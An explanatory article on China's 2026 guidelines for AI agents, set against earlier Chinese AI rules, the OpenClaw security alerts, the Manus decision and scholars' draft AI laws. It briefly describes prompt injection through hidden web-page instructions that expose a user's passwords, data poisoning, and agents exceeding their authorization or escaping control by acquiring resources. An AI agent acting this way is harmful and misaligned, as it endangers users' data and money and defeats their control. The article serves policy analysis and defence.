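# China's 2026 AI agent guidelines and the earlier rules around them

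## AI agents and the kinds of rules China uses

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents, the country's first national policy document devoted to AI agents. The three were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and AI; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees industry and telecoms. The guidelines, as official English reports call them, define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the wording of Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). They include measures to spread the use of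 agents and to keep them safe. China already had several sets of AI rules, but regulators had aimed each of them at a technology other than agents.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. If someone in Nanjing asks one for a train to Shanghai on Friday morning, it replies with a list of trains, perhaps with a wrong departure time. The person, who may or may not notice the mistake, then has to open a ticketing app and buy a seat.

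An agent may contain the same language model as the chatbot. It differs mostly in the software around the model, which gives the model access to tools such as a web browser, the person's calendar, the ticketing account and a payment service. Given the same request, the model writes a call to one of these tools instead of a reply. The surrounding program runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call. The agent reads the calendar, finds a meeting at eleven, searches for trains that arrive before it, logs in to the person's account and pays. If the agent gets a train time wrong, it buys the wrong ticket, whereas a person reading the chatbot's list might catch the error before buying.

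To work like this, an agent needs permissions that a plain chatbot does not. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in China in early 2026, can read files on the user's computer, read environment variables (settings in which programs often keep passwords and access keys), call outside services and install extensions, according to the official alert translated in GMT8 Press' *National Internet Emergency Response Center issues a security risk warning for OpenClaw* (2026). It holds these permissions while it reads material written by strangers. Yicai's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a web page to trick OpenClaw when it opens the page. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can expose the user's passwords when the target is an agent, whereas a chatbot without tools would give a strange answer.

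Chatbots and agents differ in degree. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is already using a tool, and many products fall somewhere between listing trains and buying the ticket.

### The ranks of Chinese rules

The demands a Chinese authority can make of the company behind such a product depend a good deal on the type of rule it uses. The National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee passes statutes, which rank highest below the constitution. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank next. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) puts both above anything a single ministry issues. Under the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), a statute can create any type of administrative penalty, and only a statute can create one that restricts personal freedom,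 such as detention.

Ministries and similar bodies write departmental rules, usually titled "measures" or "provisions", with numbered articles and an effective date. Several of China's AI rules take this form. A ministerial meeting decides on the text, the head of the department signs an order, and the text is then published in the official gazettes. If a subject falls under two or more departments, they must either issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation.

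The Legislation Law also requires a departmental rule to implement a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without that basis, a ministry may not use a rule to add to the obligations of citizens and companies or to expand its own powers.

Departmental rules are also limited in the penalties they can set. If a statute or administrative regulation already penalises some conduct, a departmental rule can only fill in details within the existing range. Otherwise, it can introduce warnings, public criticism and modest fines, but it cannot by itself provide for suspending a business or revoking a licence. The State Council's 2021 notice on applying the penalty law, *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知*, caps those fines at 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars), or 200,000 yuan where the violation affects citizens' lives and health or financial security and has done harm. Higher fines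 need the State Council's approval. These sums are trivial for a large technology company, so a departmental rule has to rely on a statute to impose a financially significant penalty.

Policy documents are not part of this hierarchy. They are often titled "opinions", and they set aims and assign tasks, mainly to officials. The penalty law bars them from creating administrative penalties, and under the 2021 notice any penalty that an administrative normative document purports to create is void. An earlier notice from the General Office of the State Council, *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知* (2018), also bars such documents from creating licences or coercive measures, and from unlawfully reducing people's rights or adding to their duties.

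Documents of this sort can still affect companies. The 2018 notice defines administrative normative documents as texts that rank below rules but concern the rights and duties of citizens and organisations and have general binding force. Not every policy document meets that definition, but those that do can matter a great deal in practice. *China's Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents*, an account of the 2018 limits in The Regulatory Review, puts the number of "red-headed" documents, named for their official letterhead, in the millions on a conservative estimate. American businesses had long complained about these documents and their uneven enforcement. Officials could issue them without the more open procedures that apply to formal rules.

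Technical standards are a separate category and can be mandatory or recommended. The numbers of mandatory national standards begin with GB, and those of recommended ones begin with GB/T. Authorities may set mandatory standards only for certain purposes, including health, the safety of life and property, national security, and the basic needs of economic and social management. The translated text in SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017) prohibits anyone from making, selling, importing or supplying a product or service that does not meet a mandatory standard. The penalties come from other laws, such as those on product quality and consumer protection.

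The state encourages companies to adopt recommended standards but does not require it. However, a company that publicly declares that it follows one faces civil liability if its products fail to meet it. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that regulators also widely refer to recommended standards when they judge whether a company has complied with the law. TC260 is the committee that drafts national standards for cybersecurity and much of AI.

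### One technology at a time

China has no single AI statute. The legislature put AI legislation into its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. Regulators have instead written a separate document for each technology or use as it became common, an approach that Legal 500 calls "small-incision" legislation. Departmental rules draw their legal authority largely from three general statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening ethical governance and security supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies.

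Before 2026 the main AI-specific texts were these, by the year in which each took effect:

- 2022: Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services
- 2023: Administrative Provisions on Deep Synthesis in Internet-based Information Services
- 2023: Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services
- 2025: Measures for the Labelling of AI-Generated and Synthesised Content

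Going by this pattern, a text on agents was more or less due by 2026. Its form was less expected, since all four earlier texts are "provisions" or "measures" and this one is a set of "opinions".

### The AI Plus target and the spread of OpenClaw

This is partly because the guidelines derive from another policy document, the Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative, usually called AI Plus in English. In that document, released on 26 August 2025, the State Council (2025) told provincial governments and ministries to bring AI into nearly every part of the economy and public life. It set a target of over 70% adoption of new-generation smart terminals (phones, computers, cars, wearables and the like) and agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. Agents appear repeatedly in the text, as tools for finance, law and logistics, as workers for jobs that are dangerous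 or hard to fill, and as a product that firms could sell under the heading "Agent as a Service".

In the Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the 70% figure covers smart terminals, agents "and other" applications together. The sentence that contains it does not specify whether this is a share of people, firms or devices. A country where many phones have built-in assistants might reach 70% with relatively few agents that can carry out tasks such as buying tickets.

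Even so, officials acted on the target, which is how a policy document takes effect without penalties. In December 2025 the Chongqing Municipal Government adopted its own plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), with a goal of over 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and over 80% by 2027. In January 2026 eight central agencies, including the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT, published the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The guidelines on agents come under the same parent document and also use the term "implementation opinions".

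The adoption of OpenClaw was less orderly. Its makers released it in 2025, and Chinese users nicknamed it "lobster" after its red logo. By early March 2026, all the major domestic cloud platforms offered one-click installation. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) reported that individuals, companies and local governments were adopting it.

Official warnings had begun on 5 February, when MIIT's National Vulnerability Database flagged "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. On 10 March the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, called the agent's default security settings "extremely fragile", as Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*. CNCERT is under the lead AI regulator, the CAC, as Trivium China's *Beijing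 throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) points out. Its alert covered prompt injection, malicious plug-ins and known software flaws, as well as the risk that the agent may misread what its user wants, even without an attacker.

On 11 March the MIIT database published "six dos and six don'ts" for using OpenClaw. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarised the list, which advised users to limit the agent's exposure to the internet and grant it only the permissions it needs. Two days later a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were exposed to the public internet, as Zhao (2026) reported in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social platform Xiaohongshu. On 22 March CNCERT and the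 Cyberspace Security Association of China issued recommendations for individual users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers, which Cui (2026) described in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*. TC260 drafted a practice guide covering the steps from installation to removal.

Four state bodies had warned about the same software in under two months, but all of their warnings were advice rather than departmental rules.

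The Cyberspace Administration of China presents the guidelines mainly as part of the AI Plus initiative. In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official of the agency described them as "a concrete measure" for carrying out that initiative. The official also mentioned privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour, and attributed these risks to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. As background, the official named phone assistants, assistants built into other devices, and cloud-based agents, but not OpenClaw. The evidence for OpenClaw's influence is that the guidelines came out less than seven weeks after the March recommendations, and that the risks the official mentioned closely match the March warnings. This is fair evidence that OpenClaw made the matter more urgent, but weaker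 evidence that there would have been no guidelines without it, since AI Safety in China records that work on national standards for agent security was already under way before the OpenClaw craze.

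## What the May 2026 guidelines say

Of the guidelines' 38 numbered items, ten deal with safety and governance, nineteen describe settings where the agencies want agents to be used, and nine cover research, standards and support for the industry. A statement of principles precedes the items, and a paragraph on implementation follows them.

The items differ a good deal in how firmly they commit anyone to act. In the full English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the agencies "explore" registration platforms, "study" security testing, "support" mandatory standards and "encourage" companies to follow standards in general. Such verbs describe work that officials intend to begin or back. "Ensure" and "prevent" are firmer, but they describe an outcome, usually without naming who is responsible for it. The word "must" does not appear in the translated items.

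The Geopolitechs translation does use "shall", but the translator added at least some instances. One sentence reads "efforts shall be made to reinforce technological foundations". The Chinese, which Sinocism prints beside its own translation, is 夯实技术底座, roughly "strengthen the technical base", with no subject and no word for "shall". An English reader could easily mistake the translated sentence for a legal duty. Geopolitechs is milder than Sinocism on the safety and reliability of agents, translating 底线要求 as "baseline requirements" where Sinocism has "bottom-line requirements". Sinocism's version is closer to the sense of a limit that development may not cross.

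### What counts as an agent

The Chinese definition joins five capabilities, from perception to execution, with "and", so read literally it covers only systems that have all five. A chatbot without tools would not qualify because it lacks the execution capability. It is less clear whether a chatbot that searches the web qualifies, because the agencies set no minimum for how much a system must do or how independently it must act.

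Otherwise the definition is broad. It does not require a language model, although Chen Xi, a researcher at an NDRC institute, told Xinhua in November that agents have a large model as their foundation. The agencies make no exception for research prototypes or tools that a company uses only in-house. Later items mention "embodied agents", meaning robots that clean, move stock or handle hazardous materials, so an agent need not be a program on a phone or computer.

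### Standards, interconnection and digital identities

Items 1 and 2 are about research. The agencies want better general models, industry-specific models, more training data, and progress on task planning and long-term memory. They also want tools that can detect an agent's non-compliant behaviour, block it and recover from it.

Item 3 calls for a system of standards covering areas including data exchange, quality evaluation, security and the interfaces between agents and other software. The agencies "support" mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Elsewhere they only "encourage" companies to build products to the relevant standards.

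The guidelines name only one agent standard, the agent interconnection protocol (AIP), a common way for agents from different makers to find and work with one another. Makers identify their agents and describe their functions in different ways, so connecting two agents takes custom work. In an explanation that Yicai reported in July, MIIT acknowledged international protocols such as MCP, which models use to call tools, and A2A, which agents use to exchange tasks, but said there was no consensus around them.

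Suppose an AI travel agent needs a room from a hotel's booking agent. With a shared protocol, it could find the hotel's agent, check its identity credential, read a standard description of what it can do, and send a request it can process. AIP was already in use on a small scale when the guidelines came out. According to *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), in the state newspaper 科技日报, a first group of pilot users that included Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom received approval in December 2025.

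In item 4 the agencies propose to study the architecture of an "intelligent internet". They would "explore" platforms on which agents register, receive a digital identity and declare their capabilities. Other parties could search for an agent and look up its developer, how it is deployed, which interface protocols it uses and which compliance certificates it holds. A hotel could then check which agent was calling its system, and who had built it, before accepting a booking. The agencies also propose research on "compliant payments" between agents and on ways to resolve conflicts among them. They recommend IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, which has enough addresses to give every agent its own.

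The agencies do not specify who would run the platforms or whether an unregistered agent could still operate. Two Chinese accounts confirm that the proposal is tentative. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), from the technology site 虎嗅, uses the word 探索 ("explore"), and a digest of Caixin's report, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, describes the registration platform as "under exploration". But work on identities has moved ahead. By late July a national standards committee had handed out the first "identity code nodes" for agents, Xinhua reported, but standards for auditing agents and for their transactions were still to come.

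### Dependence and decision authority

Item 5 opens with a call for faster research on policies, regulations and ethical norms for agents, which suggests that the agencies saw this document as an early step. They want to use professional institutions' content libraries and review procedures to help ensure that agents follow the law and "mainstream societal values". They also want to stop agents from using human-like techniques or a data advantage to spread harmful values or engage in "algorithmic exploitation", which they don't define. They are particularly concerned that minors and the elderly could become addicted to agents or emotionally dependent on them. This concern fits a companion chatbot better than an agent that buys tickets, but a product that runs errands and remembers its user for months could raise the problems of both.

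The part of the guidelines that bears most directly on product design is item 6, on decision authority. It distinguishes three classes of decision:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorization
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users are to keep the right to know what an agent does by itself, and the final say over it. Agents must not exceed the scope of the user's authorization. The wording of this last rule is among the strongest in the document. Both 虎嗅's paraphrase (不得) and the digest of Caixin's report use "must not".

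However, the agencies do not assign any decision to a class. Their instruction is to "clearly define the boundaries", which has not yet been done. Geopolitechs lists some of the questions this will raise, such as whether an agent may delete files, email customers or approve loans.

### Sorting the steps of a travel booking

A user might ask an agent for a flight from Shanghai to Tokyo next week for no more than 5,000 yuan (about 700 US dollars). 虎嗅 breaks a similar request into many operations, from reading the calendar to submitting the order, paying and perhaps changing the ticket later. Four steps illustrate how item 6 might apply: searching, holding a seat, paying, and sharing passport data.

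Searching belongs most naturally with the decisions an agent makes by itself. It costs nothing, and the user can ignore the results.

Holding a seat could be treated the same way if the hold is free and lapses after a day. If the airline charges for the hold or for giving up the seat, the agent is spending the user's money and ought to have authorization. The agencies give no threshold, either in yuan or in how easily the user can undo the action, for moving a decision from one class to the next.

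Payment requires authorization on almost any reading, but it is unclear whether the budget the user has already named is enough. The agent might find a non-refundable ticket for 4,900 yuan with two changes of plane, which is within the budget but not what the user wanted. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026), a legal commentary from Yicai's Chinese-language service (第一财经), notes that a single general authorization may not match the scope of a particular task, and that the scope may be hard to establish in a dispute. The user's final say does not settle the matter, because item 6 does not specify when the user can exercise it. A right to object is worth very little to the buyer of a non-refundable ticket unless it can be used before payment.

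Some products already complete purchases within seconds. Economic Daily described in October how one took a spoken request for a cinema ticket and a coffee, chose a seat, compared prices and placed the order. A confirmation screen would slow this down, and developers have a commercial reason to leave it out. An industry guide that Xinhua's website and its partners published in June requires human review of operations involving funds, but only for financial services.

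Passport data is the hardest of the four to classify. The airline needs the number for an international flight, and the user cannot take it back once the agent has sent it. A cautious developer would treat this as the user's decision alone and have the agent stop while the user types the number in. Another might store the number and send it to any airline the user has approved. Item 6 is compatible with both designs. It also doesn't cover what happens when the agent passes the job to a second agent, such as a ticket reseller's. 虎嗅 proposes that the second agent's permissions should never exceed those of the first, but the guidelines contain no such rule.

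Item 6 mentions only the user's authorization, but the consent of the company that runs the ticketing app might also matter. In some unfair-competition cases, Chinese courts have held that a third party needs the platform's permission as well as the user's before it takes data from the platform. 第一财经 argues against making this a general rule for agents, because the user's agent would then need the app's approval to press a search button that the user may lawfully press without it. The commentary also accepts that platforms legitimately worry about mass automated activity beyond what users have authorized.

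That argument is persuasive for a single booking but less so for an agent that queries an airline thousands of times an hour. Officials have since given app companies some say over agents' access. In November, MIIT published a notice on phones and other devices with pre-installed agents, which encourages app developers to declare whether they agree to let agents call their apps, Xinhua reported.

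### Behavioral controls, security and misuse

Once someone has drawn the line between the three classes, software has to enforce it. Item 7 calls for "embedded rules" and "behavioral guardrails". Developers can train the model to avoid certain actions, but it may still write a call that it should not. They can also make the surrounding program check each call before running it. 虎嗅 calls this check an action control layer, which verifies the agent's identity and permissions, estimates the risk, and then runs the call, blocks it or asks a person. In the Tokyo example, it could refuse any payment above 5,000 yuan whatever the model had written, but it could not tell that two changes of plane were unwelcome.

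The agencies also want records that others can verify and trace, and propose to "explore" using blockchain for this in "key application scenarios". A blockchain is a shared record in which each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so later tampering can be detected. A blockchain would make it hard for a company to alter an agent's records after an accident, but it cannot guarantee that the original entries were accurate. Item 7 does not specify what a record should contain, how long companies should keep it or who may read it.

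Items 8 and 9 address the kinds of weakness officials had found in OpenClaw. Item 8 covers the agent itself and lists data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms, software vulnerabilities and loss of control. The agencies mostly propose research. They want to "study" testing methods and "explore" a system for evaluating agents' security.

Item 9 covers the supply chain. An agent usually depends on a model from one company, online services from others and extensions from developers its user doesn't know, and a flaw in any of these can give an attacker the agent's permissions. The agencies want security standards that cover development through maintenance, and tighter management of model access, calls to outside services and extension tools. They also propose exploring a way for companies to share warnings. Neither item 8 nor item 9 names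 prompt injection, though it was among the main dangers in the March alert on OpenClaw, but "attack detection" in item 8 is broad enough to include it.

Item 10 concerns people who use a working agent to do harm, for example through automated attacks, invasions of privacy, false information or online fraud. It calls for continuous monitoring, in which people and software together review what agents do and can intercept it.

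### Tiered governance

Item 11 describes two levels of supervision, which the agencies would "prudently implement" depending on an agent's use and potential impact.

The cyberspace authorities and the relevant sector's regulator are to decide which uses are permissible in "sensitive sectors and key industries". They are then to apply measures "such as" filing, testing and product recall, in accordance with existing laws, regulations and security standards. The CAC or its local office would presumably oversee a hospital's diagnostic agent together with the health authorities. The developer might have to register the product's details, pass tests and withdraw the product if it proved dangerous. The agencies do not explain what recalling software involves. It could mean removing a version from app stores or disabling copies already in use.

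For lower-risk fields "such as daily entertainment and office work", the agencies rely on companies' assessments of their own compliance, information reporting, the rules of the platforms that carry agents, and industry self-regulation. Officials would help by improving testing tools. The item does not mention prior approval for these uses.

The dividing line is the field in which someone uses an agent, not the size or general capability of the underlying model. The same software could fall on one side in a design studio and on the other in a bank. This is sensible up to a point, because a wrong answer about a loan does more damage than one about a film. But the agencies don't list the sensitive sectors. Geopolitechs expects them to include finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport, energy and public security, which is plausible but an inference. The agencies come closest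 to a list in item 3, which gives the four fields where they support mandatory standards.

Many agents fit neither description. A phone assistant that books flights is not doing entertainment or office work, and its task involves both transport and payments, but nobody would expect it to go through the same tests as an air traffic system. An office agent that summarises patients' records is equally hard to classify.

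Local governments had not worked out the tiers by autumn either. In October 科技日报 reported on ten measures for agents in which four Beijing municipal departments promised to "explore" a tiered and classified system of supervision. Beijing is a leading centre of the industry, so if the tiers had been ready anywhere, they probably would have been ready there.

### Testing, self-regulation and credit

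Because the lower tier relies heavily on companies, items 12 to 14 set out measures meant to hold them accountable. Item 12 calls for third-party testing of agents' functions, performance, quality and compliance. It also encourages testing bodies to accept each other's results, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test. Users could consult the results when choosing an agent.

In item 13, the agencies "encourage" industry associations and large companies to write their own rules on compliance, algorithms, intellectual property and fair competition. They also "guide" platforms and service providers towards fair user agreements and privacy policies that make clear who is responsible for what. This is the closest the guidelines come to addressing who pays when an agent buys the wrong ticket. They leave that question to applicable general law and to contracts, which the platforms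 draft and most users accept without reading.

Item 14 proposes voluntary credit evaluation, run by industry organizations, for developers, platforms and service providers. Conduct that would count against a company includes abusing the technology, inducing people to spend, false advertising and hiding defects. The agencies also refer to "lawful disciplinary actions" for such conduct, which seems inconsistent with a voluntary scheme. They may mean that a poor rating harms a company's reputation, while any official penalty has to rest on another law. A company with something to hide could decline to be rated, unless customers or platforms began to require it.

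### Where the agencies want agents used

Items 15 to 33 name 19 application scenarios in scientific research, industry, consumption, public welfare and social governance. In finance, the agencies want agents that spot risky loans, stolen credit cards and money laundering. On phones, cars and home devices, they want agents that can work across several apps to complete tasks such as shopping and paying bills. In the courts, they want agents that organise case files, review evidence and draft legal documents. The wording is more cautious for public welfare and social governance. In Geopolitechs' translation, eight of the nine items in those areas, all but healthcare, open with "explore", while none of the ten on research, industry and consumption does. The Chinese text of the finance item, as quoted by the Chongqing news site 华龙网, begins with 研发, "research and develop". The statement of principles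 is similarly cautious. It includes the phrase 先易后难, "the easy before the difficult", which Geopolitechs translates more loosely as "gradual, step-by-step implementation".

Items 34 to 38 cover the industry that is meant to supply all this. The agencies want open-source communities to work on agents and make them compatible with open-source chips and operating systems. They promote alliances, shared laboratories, "agent software stores", and public tenders and competitions that would bring developers their first customers. They also plan pilot programmes in important sectors and support for companies that sell abroad and have to adapt their agents to local law.

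Under the closing paragraph, the three agencies are to coordinate the work and refine "supporting policies". They are also to build a set of indicators for agent development, monitor progress and adjust the measures as they go. None of the 38 items has a deadline.

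## Three readings of the guidelines

Commentators have read these 38 items in three ways. Some think the agencies have opened a new branch of regulation that covers what AI does for people as well as what it generates. Others see the document as mainly industrial policy. Legal scholars who want a national AI law have reason to see it as a stopgap. These readings overlap. One Geopolitechs commentary argues both that the agencies are governing something new and that they are thinking like industrial planners.

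### A new branch of regulation

Regulators can judge a chatbot by its output, such as whether an answer is illegal or an image carries the required label. But an agent can do damage without producing anything objectionable. In the Tokyo example, every message the agent sent to the airline could be accurate and lawful, and the user would still have a non-refundable ticket with two changes of plane. A rule on content does not cover the agent's mistake, which was buying that ticket.

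Geopolitechs bases its reading on this difference. Until May, Chinese AI regulation had concentrated on generative models, filing, content moderation and data. That month, by this account, the agencies first treated agents as a "governance object in its own right" rather than as another application of a language model. Features that product teams used to decide alone, such as automatic payment, could become matters for regulators. The plans for registration and digital identities go further because they concern an internet on which agents deal directly with one another. Geopolitechs also expects the cost of entering a market to rise with the risk of the setting. A company selling agents to hospitals or banks would have to compete on its test records and audits as well as the quality of its model.

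Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, finds a similar gap in the older texts. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao writes that the Interim Measures for generative AI and other early rules dealt mostly with content safety, algorithms and data protection, and gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents. Zhao was discussing developments of July 2026, however, so this is better evidence that a gap existed than that the May document filled it. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) described regulation specific to agents as "nascent" in October 2025. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) is more guarded than Geopolitechs about what changed in May, since it describes groundwork rather than a branch of regulation.

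Some lawyers thought the existing system was nearly complete. On 29 April, nine days before the guidelines came out, the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) surveyed China's AI rules and concluded that the system had "basically taken shape" (已基本成型). It covered measures from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the Anthropomorphic Measures, an April 2026 departmental rule on AI services that offer continuous emotional interaction. If Han Kun is right, an agent is a new product under a mostly finished set of rules. The guidelines offer some support for this view, since their principles call for a governance framework that fits existing laws and regulations.

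### Industrial policy

Half of the 38 items promote particular uses of agents and only ten concern safety and governance, which favours the view that the document is mainly industrial policy.

Wang Xinrui, a partner at the law firm Shihui Partners, thinks the agencies wrote the guidelines for governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the big platform companies. According to the summary of Wang's comments in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the guidelines give these organisations rules for running pilots, testing products and building infrastructure. A manager at a state-owned bank who wants to try an agent can now cite a national document in support. Wang also considers the date important, because 2026 is the year officials have to push towards the 2027 adoption target. Central coordination of interfaces and quality tests would also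 keep companies from each building the same things, which Wang calls "low-level involution", a form of wasteful competition.

The University of Hong Kong's data protection office reached a similar view within days. Its *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes a "typical top-down approach" that starts from 19 priority uses, and contrasts it with the "bottom-up" framework for agents that Singapore issued in January 2026.

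China's approach is to deploy agents before the rules are complete, which Geopolitechs sums up as "deploy first, govern along the way". Many American experts worry that an agent could slip out of control by acquiring money or computing power that nobody gave it. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts reply that such scenarios assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". In practice, people can cap an agent's computing quota and credit, restrict its access and switch it off. Defenders of the approach argue that if those limits hold, mistakes stay small and officials can learn from them.

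The weak point is the assumption that somebody sets the limits. The March warnings about OpenClaw suggest that many of its users had not set them.

Counting items is also a crude way to weigh a document, because one enforceable limit on what an agent may buy would matter more to most companies than nineteen paragraphs of encouragement. Trivium China sees a "familiar dual-track playbook" in the guidelines, in which Beijing speeds up development and tightens security at the same time. This reading seems closer to the text than one that chooses between development and security, although it leaves open which of them officials would favour when they conflict.

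### The Manus decision

Eleven days before the guidelines appeared, Chinese officials blocked the sale of Manus, one of the best-known agent companies. The NDRC announced on 27 April 2026 that its office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The NDRC later co-signed the guidelines.

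Manus is a general-purpose agent that came out in March 2025. DigiChina cites a journalist who got better results from it than from ChatGPT's research tool, despite problems with speed and stability. On 29 December 2025 its makers announced that they were "joining Meta", the American owner of Facebook. The price was 2 billion US dollars. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) adds that the deal closed that month and that Meta had integrated Manus's operations by the time China ordered the deal unwound.

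Formally, the transaction took place outside China. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* notes that the buyer was a Delaware company and that the seller's public-facing entity was a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. Chinese officials nevertheless summoned the two founders to Beijing for meetings in March and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Meta maintained that the deal met all legal requirements.

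China prohibited the Meta-Manus deal under security review measures in force since 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, believes this was the first publicly reported use of the measures to prohibit a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls it the first publicly confirmed case in which the review unwound a cross-border AI deal.

The digest of Caixin's report on the guidelines treats the decision as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as a strategically sensitive industry. That reading fits the guidelines well, because the agencies want agents to work with open-source chips and operating systems, which Geopolitechs connects with a long-standing effort to avoid dependence on foreign technology. Officials with that aim would be reluctant to let an American competitor take over a leading developer. The decision is also compatible with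 the guidelines' support for companies that sell abroad, since officials may object to losing the company but not to the export of its product. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a Chinese commentary defending the decision, argues that it was not a ban on AI companies going overseas.

It is harder to judge how much the decision reveals about agents in particular. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) notes that the NDRC's statement was one line long. The statement gave no reasons beyond "laws and regulations". Officials might also have blocked the sale of a Chinese chatbot company, or they might have objected mainly to Meta as the buyer. The order came a few weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and O'Melveny considers its timing "hardly accidental" given the two countries' rivalry over AI. The decision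 is strong evidence that Beijing cared who owned this agent company, but weaker evidence about the purpose of the guidelines, which mention neither Manus nor foreign ownership.

### Draft laws from scholars

One reason to see the guidelines as a stopgap is that they leave some matters for later, above all the boundaries of decision authority. Several groups of scholars have drafted an AI law. Three of these drafts predate the guidelines and cover AI in general, so they support the need for a statute but are not responses to the May document.

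Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote one proposed AI law, and a group at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote another. Each is about 30 pages long and is meant as a comprehensive statute, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) examined the Academy's proposal in August 2023. The State Council announced that year that it would work towards an AI law.

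The third draft came from Nanjing University on 9 April 2026 and is 13 pages long. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a short "basic law" of principles, with separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The draft bans some uses, including large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. It classes others as high-risk, including uses in critical infrastructure, courts, administrative enforcement, education, employment, finance and healthcare. This is roughly the list of sensitive sectors that the guidelines lack. But the Nanjing scholars deliberately leave most of the detail to lower-ranking texts such as departmental rules, so even if their law passed, ministries would still have to decide, for example, whether an agent may pay for a flight without asking the user.

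A more recent proposed AI law from Zhejiang University deals with agents directly. The first version, published on 24 September 2026, has 99 articles, which the drafters cut down from 174 after visiting more than 20 companies. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital rule of law, explained the central idea in Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), which is that risk comes from a poor match between what a system can do, how reliably it judges, and the task someone gives it. The draft therefore grades systems by capability (four levels, from assistance to autonomous execution) and cognitive maturity (four levels), and grades tasks by impact (three levels). An agent that can work for hours but cannot recognise an abnormal situation might be acceptable for sorting files but not for controlling a machine near people.

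This approach would be more precise than the guidelines' tiers, which depend mainly on the field of use, but it would also be harder to apply. Sun concedes that the drafters still have to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a mismatch makes a system unsuitable.

The second version followed on 7 November, and *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) describes its detailed rules on agents. Users would have to be able to specify the purpose of a task, the agent's permissions, how long those permissions last and whether the agent may pass the task to another agent. The agent could not widen its permissions by reinterpreting the task or calling a different tool. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gives the example that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants may not go on to order a meal. But if the user has let it choose any set meal within a budget, picking a more expensive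 one does not by itself exceed the authorization. By the same reasoning, the 4,900-yuan ticket to Tokyo would probably be authorized if the budget was the user's only condition.

For transfers and other actions with serious or hard-to-reverse consequences, the draft requires human confirmation in proportion to the risk, or limits the user has set in advance, such as the payee and amount. It also treats the user's permission and the platform's permission as separate. A platform that already lets its own agent place orders through an interface could not reject another company's agent just because that company is a competitor. If an agent reads the screen and imitates clicks because no interface exists, the draft doesn't require the platform to allow this, but doesn't treat it as automatically unlawful either.

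When something goes wrong, each company would be liable according to its fault, its control over the relevant step and its part in causing the loss. The company that serves the user would have to accept the complaint even if another firm's model had failed. Whoever held the records would normally have 15 working days to respond to a request for them.

This is the most concrete argument for a statute, because it answers questions that the May guidelines leave open and that users and companies will bring to court. But the draft leaves some of the hardest cases to the existing Civil Code. If an agent exceeds its authority when placing an order, for instance, the code would determine whether the user is bound by it. A new statute may be less necessary for those cases than for permissions and access.

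### The dispute over timing

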